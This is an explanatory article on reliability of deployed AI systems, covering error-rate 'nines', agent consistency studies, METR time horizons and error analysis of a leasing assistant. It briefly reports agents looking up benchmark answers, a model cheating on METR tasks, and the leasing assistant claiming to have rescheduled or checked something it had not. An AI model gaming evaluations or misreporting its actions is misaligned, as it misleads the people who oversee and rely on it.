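# Closing the final error-rate gap in deployed AI systems: failure-mode analysis and human oversight

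## Why the last errors are the expensive ones

Every AI system in everyday use makes some mistakes, whether it answers tenants' questions, reads addresses on envelopes or drives a car. A first version that is right 90% of the time is often quick to build, but reaching 99% or 99.9% can take years. Teams can remove the causes of the remaining errors one at a time or have a person in the process catch the errors, and most do some of both.

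The error rate is the share of cases of a stated kind that a deployed system gets wrong. The kind of case matters because an address reader might do very well on typed envelopes and badly on handwritten ones. Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% right is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. It is easy to underestimate the work involved from the percentages, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but requires eliminating nine out of every ten remaining errors.

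A failure mode is a specific, recurring way a system goes wrong, with a cause that someone can fix. For example, an invoice reader might swap the day and month in European dates. Systems typically have a few failure modes that occur every day and many that occur rarely. The rare ones are called the long tail, and together they make up much of the error rate.

Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The person can come in at three points:

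- Before the action. The system proposes something and a person approves or rejects it.
- When the system asks. The system handles most cases alone and hands over those where its own confidence is low. This is deferral.
- Afterwards. A person audits finished cases, usually a sample. That comes too late for the cases in the sample, but it can turn up failure modes nobody knew about.

All of these depend on the person noticing the error, which people often fail to do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence against it, or without looking for any evidence. Experimenters have measured it in doctors, among others. Higher accuracy doesn't obviously make the reviewer's job easier. At 99.9% accuracy, someone who has to approve every output sees 999 correct ones for each wrong one.

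### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the problem in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, the robotaxi company, gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. More than ten years later, he still called self-driving "not even near done". He calls the work in between the march of nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and after that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said that in about five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", which works out to roughly two years per nine.

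This is a practitioner's rule of thumb. Karpathy offered no data for it, didn't define the cases he was counting, and wasn't sure whether the number was two or three. He also said the gap between demo and product is wide where failure has serious consequences, as in driving or production software, but much less of a problem in casual programming, where a bug hurts nobody.

Other estimates of how quickly the work increases differ from Karpathy's. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, cite the same interview but say each nine takes about as much work as all the earlier ones together, which is much steeper than what he said. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, goes further, saying that the next increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. That cost includes spare machines and the time of engineers who could have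 been building something users would see. The figure is for keeping services running reliably, so it probably doesn't transfer to the accuracy of AI answers. Still, the spread in these estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the last errors take the most work per error to prevent. Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests and each nine takes two years of work. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 9,000 errors, going to 99.9% prevents another 900, and going to 99.99% prevents another 90. The work needed to prevent a single error rises tenfold with each step.

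### Steps compound

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a task in a chain of steps, such as reading the request, looking something up, making a plan, calling another program, and checking the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. Nikhil Mungel calculated this for ten steps in a guest post for VentureBeat, and the column for fifty steps uses the same formula.

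| Each step succeeds | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

For a ten-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time. A component that seems reliable enough on its own may therefore fail far too often to be used in the whole task.

A programmer writing in O'Reilly Radar in early 2026 built a small exercise in which errors carry forward. A chatbot had to keep a running score through seven steps, counting certain words in a sentence at each one, without using tools or writing out its reasoning. In one run, it counted two words with double letters at the first step when there were six. It got all six later counts right, but the score was now too low, so at step three it multiplied when it should have subtracted, and it finished with 44 instead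 of 60. The programmer had picked a known weakness of language models, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes in general, but it does show how one early mistake can undo a lot of correct work.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but failures often come together, for instance when several steps rely on a login service that goes down. If the same requests fail at every step, the chain does better than the formula predicts, and Mungel advises fixing the shared service first. An agent might also notice a mistake and repair it, though in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems struggled with. The reliability of current agents should therefore be measured rather than derived from a formula.

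### The long tail

The second reason the last errors take so much work to fix is that they have many different causes. Suppose a system gets 10% of requests wrong, and 1,000 failure modes account for all of these errors. The second most common mode is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and the k-th is 1/k as frequent. Real systems won't follow this curve exactly, but they plausibly have a few common causes and many rare ones.

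To get the frequencies, add up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/1,000, which gives about 7.49. The commonest mode therefore causes 10% divided by 7.49, or 1.3% of all requests to fail, which is one in 75. The k-th mode appears once in about 75 × k requests. Now let the team fix the modes in order, commonest first:

| Error rate after the fixes | Modes fixed in total | The last one fixed appeared once in |
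|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 1,800 requests |
| 2.5% | 154 | 11,500 requests |
| 1% | 473 | 35,000 requests |
| 0.1% | 928 | 69,000 requests |

The first 24 fixes halve the errors. A team at that stage can feel nearly done, but it still has 449 fixes to go before it reaches 99%.

The number of fixes alone roughly follows Karpathy's rule, since the second nine takes 473 and the third takes another 455. (This is limited support for the rule, because the fourth would take only 65. The example runs out of failure modes at 1,000, whereas new users and situations keep exposing new ones in a real product.) But the work per fix varies, because the team has to find each failure first. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see the most common failure mode once or twice, but has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing the 473rd. If it does appear, it will appear only once, with no second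 example to help tell a recurring cause from a fluke.

The example also assumes that the team works in the ideal order and that no fix breaks anything. In practice, a fix can introduce a new failure, called a regression, and each of the hundreds of fixes carries that risk.

### Proving that the errors are gone

Suppose the team believes its system has reached 99.9% accuracy and tests this by running n cases, with no failures. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A claim of 99% accuracy therefore takes 300 clean cases, 99.9% takes 3,000, and 99.99% takes 30,000. Each extra nine requires ten times as many test cases, however much the engineering effort changes.

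The test is also hard to pass. A system with an error rate of one in 1,000 will get through 3,000 cases without a failure only one time in twenty. To have even odds of passing, it needs an error rate of about one in 4,300, less than a quarter of the rate the team wants to demonstrate. A team that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,700 cases. The cases have to resemble those the system will handle in use, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the team changes the system. Makers of driverless cars face the same calculation, with miles in place of cases.

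The same rule applies to a single rare failure mode. If the 473rd mode from the example appears once in 35,000 requests, the team would need to observe about 106,000 requests without that failure before the team could say with confidence that the fix worked. A test that deliberately provokes the failure avoids this wait, but the team can only write one if it understands the cause.

All of this assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but the answer keys for test sets contain mistakes. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran twelve models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found wrong keys for 63 of them, or 1.2%. A system that answered every question correctly would score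 only 98.8%, so the exam could not show that it had reached 99% accuracy.

Other tests are worse. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, mostly ones on which strong models disagreed or which all twelve models in the study missed. The auditing model raised 136 objections, and 125 held up after a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, went over each one. In the largest group of questions, most of the problems were ambiguous wording or a second answer just as defensible as the official one, and only a handful of keys were plainly wrong. Dropping the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. One model's measured error rate fell from 13.2% to 10.1% without any change to the model. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the auditing model might share blind spots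 with the models it was helping to grade. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

An error rate of one or two percentage points in the answer key hardly matters when a system is 80% accurate. At 99% accuracy, the key's error rate can exceed the system's, so the team has to pay for a more accurate key before it can measure the system's remaining errors.

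Home-made tests have the same problem. The programmer in O'Reilly Radar also had a language model play blackjack according to written strategies, with automatic checks on each hand. In the first run, the reported pass rate was 57%, but the true figure was 31% because the checking step was passing nearly everything. Three AI advisers reviewed the setup and missed the bug. Later, a different AI check, which scored whether the player had followed the strategy, was wrong 73% of the time. Replacing it with a lookup table raised the pass rate from 48% to 79%, the largest gain of the project. The increase came from more than 150 hands that the old check had wrongly failed, not from any improvement in the model's play.

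### Rare errors can do most of the harm

An error rate counts a wrong opening time and a leaked customer database as one error each. A team, or the public, presumably cares about expected harm, which is how often each failure mode happens times the damage it does when it happens, added up over all the modes.

An assistant might have two failure modes. Once in 100 requests it gives a wrong opening time, which costs someone $5. Once in a million requests it leaks private records, which costs $1 million. The expected harm per request is 5 cents from wrong opening times and $1 from leaks. If the team eliminates wrong opening times, the error rate drops from 1% to one in a million, a gain of four nines, but the expected harm drops by less than 5%. Nearly all the harm comes from the leak, which a tester would almost never see. By the rule of three, it would take three million requests without a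 leak to show with 95% confidence that leaks happen less than once in a million requests.

A car crash can injure or kill people, but Karpathy thought the possible damage from bad code was "almost unbounded". He gave the example of a security hole that exposes hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers.

The later nines of accuracy can also be unnecessary when errors are less severe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage Simon Willison quoted on his blog, note that perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for systems that learn from statistics, but that ad targeting and fraud detection don't need it. Such systems are useful if they improve on what came before. Errors become a problem in consumer products because people expect these products to work every time, like ordinary software.

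So it makes sense to rank failure modes by frequency times damage rather than by frequency alone. But the damage from a failure that has never happened is a guess, and for the rarest failures the frequency is a guess too.

### What a better model changes

One objection is that this describes teams patching a fixed system, whereas a new model can remove hundreds of failure modes at once. Patel suggested something similar to Karpathy, that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from scratch, while today's general models already have them. Karpathy agreed that the models generalise better than anything he had at Tesla, but said they were still fallible, with many gaps left to fill.

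There is good evidence for the objection. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, tested how well AI systems detect errors in policy research papers. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models missed one in six, and in July one of them caught 99%. Going from missing 17% to missing 1% is more than a full nine in five months, and people who use these checkers got it by switching models. Equal effort per nine is just wrong as a description of what those users went through. (It might still describe the companies that trained the models, whose effort doesn't show up in the figures.)

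The 99% applies only to papers with a single error, though, and detection gets worse when a paper contains several. The models' stated confidence also doesn't match their actual success closely enough to decide which papers a human can skip. The blackjack project had a smaller gain of the same sort. Two rounds of work on the instructions had added a total of five points to the pass rate, and switching models then raised it from 84% to 94%. The switch cut failures from 16% to 6%, which is a big improvement for very little work but still less than half a nine.

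The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that it has dropped 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, then more slowly. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

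The price has fallen for a fixed level of performance, here 75% correct, which is a 25% error rate and short of even the first nine (90% accuracy). Cheaper answers help indirectly, since a team can afford to run the model several times and compare the results, or have a second model check the first. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post argued that the price of finished work also includes the retries, the checking and the person who signs off, and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. That seems right, although the commenter gave no numbers.

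The equal-effort rule therefore breaks when many failure modes share a cause inside the model, such as weak arithmetic or poor reading, and someone else has already fixed it. The rule holds up better when the cause lies outside the model, such as an outdated customer record, a policy document that contradicts itself, or a connection that times out, or when the new model has the same weaknesses as the old one. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a June 2026 post by a company that sells evaluations, gives some evidence that such shared weaknesses are common. When two models from different labs both failed the same business task, they had at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. If that holds generally, one model checking another will miss more errors than their separate error rates would suggest.

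The strongest public models of late 2026 have not closed the gap on ordinary office work. The November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Kelly Hong tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and that none met the standard for an employee.

A new model also does little to reduce the work of proving that errors are rare. The team has to run its 3,000 cases again, because the new model may fail where the old one didn't. Generating 3,000 answers would have cost $900 at the January 2025 price for those science questions, and $1.20 at the later price. But someone still has to check whether each answer is right, which takes 100 hours at two minutes per answer.

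## AI agents given the same task five times

An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right might fail the same 20% every time, or it might have a 20% chance of failing each task. A single round of testing gives the same error rate either way. A team can reproduce consistent failures and look for their causes, but an agent that fails at random may pass a test and then fail the same test the next time.

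In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents each task five times. The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, each with one checkable answer. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. The group used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

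The researchers then tested the agents under harder conditions. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of returned data, such as the date style. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the full record of each interaction for broken rules. The researchers set randomness to zero for models that had such a setting. Results still varied between runs, partly because rounding inside the model depends on how busy the servers are.

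The study scores four things:

- Consistency is how alike repeated runs are in their outcome, their steps and their cost.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when a tool fails, a format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks a rule and how little harm follows when it does.

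The overall reliability score averages the first three. The group left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

### Any run or every run

If p is the share of runs on one task that succeed, that task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does a task that fails five times out of five. With four successes, p is 0.8, 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the score is 0.36. With three successes it is only 0.04. (An earlier version of the formula gave every mixed task a zero. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the group corrected it for the published paper, so the older consistency figures aren't comparable.)

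Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent. In five runs, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can try five times and keep the best result, but an airline with five customers making the same request needs all five runs to succeed.

| Agent with 80% accuracy | Succeeds at least once in five runs | Succeeds in all five | Outcome consistency |
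|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

Random failures also make a fix harder to check. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an agent that used to fail a task one time in five needs 14 successful runs in a row to show that its failure rate has gone down.

### Accuracy rose much faster than consistency

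The group publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard. In late November 2026, the newest models it covered were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it lacks the strongest current ones. The figures below come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Airline tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Runs with no broken rule |
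|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 94% |

Accuracy almost quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, while consistency barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score is respectable mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. The table's figures fit three runs of each task (62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%), not the five that the paper describes. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 7, so they differ in consistency by only two tasks.

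GPT-5.5 was less consistent on the open-ended GAIA questions than on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score, which includes steps and costs, of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. The group suggests that there are more ways to fail on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more possible routes to an answer.

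"Hardly improved" is a slightly harsh summary of the corrected scores. Averaged over both benchmarks, the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, and the other eleven all score lower. The difference is partly arithmetic, because an agent with 80% accuracy doesn't fail often enough to score below 0.36, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

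Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instruction caused more problems. The most sensitive agent kept only 76% of its normal accuracy, even though the changes were minor. An agent should book the same flight whether a customer writes "Friday AM" or "Friday morning."

Rule violations became much rarer. The airline agents had to verify the customer's identity, make only authorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, and follow policy even when a customer tried to get around it. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The remaining violations were not much milder. A judge model rated the severity of each one as low, medium or high, which the study counts as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Runs that broke a rule averaged 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, though the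 GPT-5.5 figure is based on about five runs.

### Confidence that picks out the errors

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The study sorts tasks into bands by stated confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of tasks. On the airline tasks, this score rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5, which still leaves GPT-5.5 with an average gap of 11 percentage points.

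Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is measured as the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent can be good at one and useless at the other. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell which 30% to check. An agent whose confidence is always 20 points too high, but higher for right answers than for wrong ones, is badly calibrated and still very useful. The team can ignore the numbers and send the lowest-ranked cases to people. This is why discrimination matters most for deferral. (How many cases to send is a separate question, which depends on what a check costs and what an error costs.)

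Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72 across the same three models, but did not clearly improve on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, has a discrimination of 0.57, while the least accurate, at 12.9%, has 0.73. Another agent, with 68.5% accuracy, has 0.80.

It isn't obvious which agent a team with human reviewers should prefer, the one with 79.2% accuracy or the one with 68.5%. Take 1,000 cases, and assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers and that reviewers correct every error they see. The errors left over are then roughly:

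| Cases that people check, least confident first | Errors left, 79.2% accurate agent | Errors left, 68.5% accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 315 |
| 200 | 154 | 177 |
| 500 | 88 | 63 |

When people check half the cases, the less accurate agent leaves fewer errors. This result rests on two generous assumptions, and real reviewers miss errors, so the exact figures don't mean much. But a team that chose its agent by accuracy alone could easily choose the one that leaves more errors after review.

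The study's confidence scores are also just what each agent reported when asked. A team might do better with another signal, such as disagreement between the agent's answers over several runs, to decide which cases to send to a person. Checking for disagreement would still miss tasks that the agent gets wrong the same way every time.

### What 24 faulty tasks did to the scores

In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, the errors included wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5.2 (xhigh)'s accuracy from 51.6% to 67.7%, its calibration from 0.68 to 0.81 and its discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75, according to *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and its counterpart for the clean tasks.

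A bad answer key especially distorts confidence scores, because an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent on the clean tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably do so.

GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could sometimes look up the answers. The group found the correct answer in a file the agent could open, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted all the answers. The group blocked these routes before producing the published scores.

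### Does enough capability make the measures redundant?

One could object that these measurements are unnecessary because reliability will follow if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can correctly state 100% confidence every time.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but call the point practically vacuous for anything less. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can also behave very differently. If an agent fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, a team can debug those tasks or keep them away from the agent, but it can do neither if the failures fall on different tasks each time.

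That reply holds for agents at around 80% accuracy, but the objection begins to matter well before agents are perfect. The lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task gets all five runs right 95% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent that always fails the same 1% of tasks. Consistency therefore matters less and less as accuracy rises past 99%. Discrimination remains important because an agent with 99% accuracy still makes ten errors in every 1,000 cases, and without some signal of where they are, a person would have to read all 1,000 to find them.

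The study has other limits, most of which are listed in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold (the program around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps), and a different one could change the results. The language model that judged safety makes mistakes. Turning randomness down to zero may also have made the agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

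### Shorter tasks at higher success rates

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures agents on more than a hundred software tasks and reports the results as lengths of time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times human experts on most of the tasks, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve of success rate against the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

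| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval on the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

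METR's figures are more encouraging than Princeton's in that success on tasks of any fixed length rose quickly. The 80% horizon went from 49 minutes to about three hours in the five months between Claude Opus 4.5 and the early Mythos Preview. But the 50% horizon grew about as fast, so people who keep giving agents the longest tasks the agents can sometimes complete will see them fail about as often as before.

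A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve would put the early Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes, compared with 17 hours at 50%. This extrapolation gives only a rough idea of how much shorter a team's tasks might have to be to gain more reliability.

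Even the existing figures are becoming less reliable. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its 50% horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR gave no 80% figure for the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

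Real work seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR horizons at 80% success, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while work inside a company depends on context that a newcomer wouldn't have. The size of the gap is less certain, because the estimates are extrapolated rather than measured by METR.

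## A leasing assistant: finding failure modes by reading its conversations

Benchmarks can help a team choose a model, but the team can't use them to find out what its own product gets wrong. Nurture Boss sells an AI assistant to managers of apartment buildings. The assistant answers tenants and prospective tenants by text message, voice, email and web chat, looks up available apartments, and books tours. It already had some customers, and the team had tried it out themselves, but they had no systematic way to find out what was going wrong in real conversations or what to fix first.

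Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, worked with the company on this. He and Shreya Shankar, a researcher at UC Berkeley, now use its anonymised data to teach the method, which they call error analysis. Someone reads traces, notes what went wrong, groups the notes into failure modes and counts how often each occurs. A trace is the full record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the assistant's replies and any calls to other programs, such as the one that books tours. Social scientists have long analysed interviews in a similar way. Husain and Shankar sell a course on error analysis, and most of the evidence for it comes from them.

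### Three conversations

In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar read through three of the company's traces.

In the first, someone texts to ask for a one-bedroom apartment where the bathroom isn't connected to the bedroom. The assistant sends three apartments and ignores the bathroom requirement. When the person repeats the request, the assistant says it will check but doesn't. It also formats its reply for a web page, so the links and bold type appear on the person's phone as brackets and asterisks.

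In the second, a woman wants a one-bedroom with a study and asks to be told when one becomes available. The assistant replies that it has no specific information. Husain notes that it should have handed her to a human.

The third looks like a success at first. A customer in California who is moving to Texas accepts the offer of a virtual tour, picks a time and gets a confirmation. But the building doesn't give virtual tours, so the scheduling tool has booked an in-person one. When the customer points out that the date is wrong, the assistant says it has rescheduled the tour, but it has actually called the booking tool a second time. The customer now has two in-person tours booked at a building 1,000 miles away.

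The reader writes a line or two about each trace without trying to work out the cause of any failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes later ones. Husain says someone who knows the product can review a trace in about 30 seconds. Strick van Linschoten (2025) puts 100 traces at about an hour in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, his notes from taking the course.

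Husain told the class that 100 was just a number to get them started. The rule is to keep reading until more traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing the existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call saturation.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Someone who knows the business should read the conversations. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) recommends asking "Has an appointment been made?" instead of "Did the tool call succeed?" In the third conversation both tool calls succeeded, so an engineer checking only for software errors would have found nothing wrong.

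Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, recommend that small and medium-sized companies give all the judgments to one expert, because several readers apply different standards and the team then spends its time settling disagreements. Nurture Boss's developers instead started by splitting the reading between them, according to an email version of *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*. They got through dozens of conversations quickly and still found the biggest problems. A single reader also has blind spots that nobody else will correct. For larger organisations, Husain and Shankar recommend using several readers and measuring how often they agree.

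The expert marks each conversation as a pass or a fail and writes down why. People using a five-point scale disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and the team still has to decide whether to fix the problem. The written reason keeps the detail that a pass or fail alone would lose.

Even one expert's standards change while grading. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes an expert at the software company Honeycomb who, partway through grading an assistant that writes database queries, realised he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently. Shankar and her co-authors call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out some of those criteria by grading. This is a good reason to go back over the earliest labels and not to write the whole rubric before reading any outputs.

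### Counting the notes

Husain found about 40 errors in his 100 or so traces. He asked a language model to suggest five or six categories for his notes, but some, such as "capability limitations", were too vague to act on. Shankar judges a category by whether another person could use it to label traces. She wouldn't know what to do with "temporal issues", but "date formatting error" would be clear enough. After editing the categories, Husain had a model assign each note to one of them, corrected the results by hand, and used a spreadsheet to count the notes in each category.

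Three categories accounted for more than 60% of the problems:

- Conversation flow, such as missing context and awkward replies.
- Failure to hand the customer over to a human.
- Rescheduling, mostly trouble with dates.

This looks much more concentrated than the long tail in the earlier worked example, where the top three of 1,000 failure modes caused about a quarter of the errors, partly because these categories are broad. "Conversation flow" covers both missing context and repeated messages, which can have different causes and need different fixes. So the team couldn't remove 60% of the problems with three changes, and needed several weeks to work through the fixes. Husain sometimes splits a large category into subcategories for this reason.

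The counts are also rough. If a problem turns up in 10 of 100 randomly chosen conversations, its true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. That is precise enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to rank two categories with 10 and 7 cases.

Severity and ease of repair matter as well as frequency. Handoff failures were less common than conversation-flow problems, but a manager might still put them first, because a tenant with a legal dispute who can't reach a person is in much more trouble than one who gets an awkward reply. Other problems are so easy to fix that their rank hardly matters. For example, an instruction not to use web formatting in text messages might be enough to remove the asterisks.

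### Fixing the dates

The assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates in phrases like "two weeks from now". The team went back to the conversations, sorted the date failures by type, wrote tests for them and measured the results as they made changes. Success at handling dates rose from 33% to 95%.

That cuts the error rate on these requests about thirteenfold, a gain of slightly more than one nine. One request in 20 still fails. Husain doesn't say how many tests there were or what the team changed. Tests written around known failures probably overstate how well the assistant handles phrases nobody thought to include. Still, an improvement this large is unlikely to be luck unless the team had only a handful of tests.

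After the fix, the team can rerun the tests whenever the system changes to catch regressions. A date test might set today's date to January 22 and require "two weeks from now" to produce February 5. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, say such a collection often grows to 100 or more cases, covering every important workflow and known failure. An agent that fails at random can pass once by luck, so some tests need several runs. Passing them doesn't guarantee that the problem is gone in real use, as Waymo found with stopped school buses.

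Not every failure mode needs its own automated test. Jacob Carter, the company's founder, found so much to fix by reading conversations that he put off building automated checks.

### Can a model do the reading?

Husain and Shankar pasted the first conversation into ChatGPT and asked what was wrong. Its answer mentioned the ignored request about the bathroom but not the formatting problem. It also criticised the assistant for listing only three apartments, which Husain thought was reasonable in a text message. They say that in their classes, ChatGPT often approves faulty conversations outright. One conversation and some classroom anecdotes are weak evidence about current models.

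A model can also go wrong when it groups the notes. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". If a model files these complaints under general performance issues, the team may never notice that slow replies are a recurring problem.

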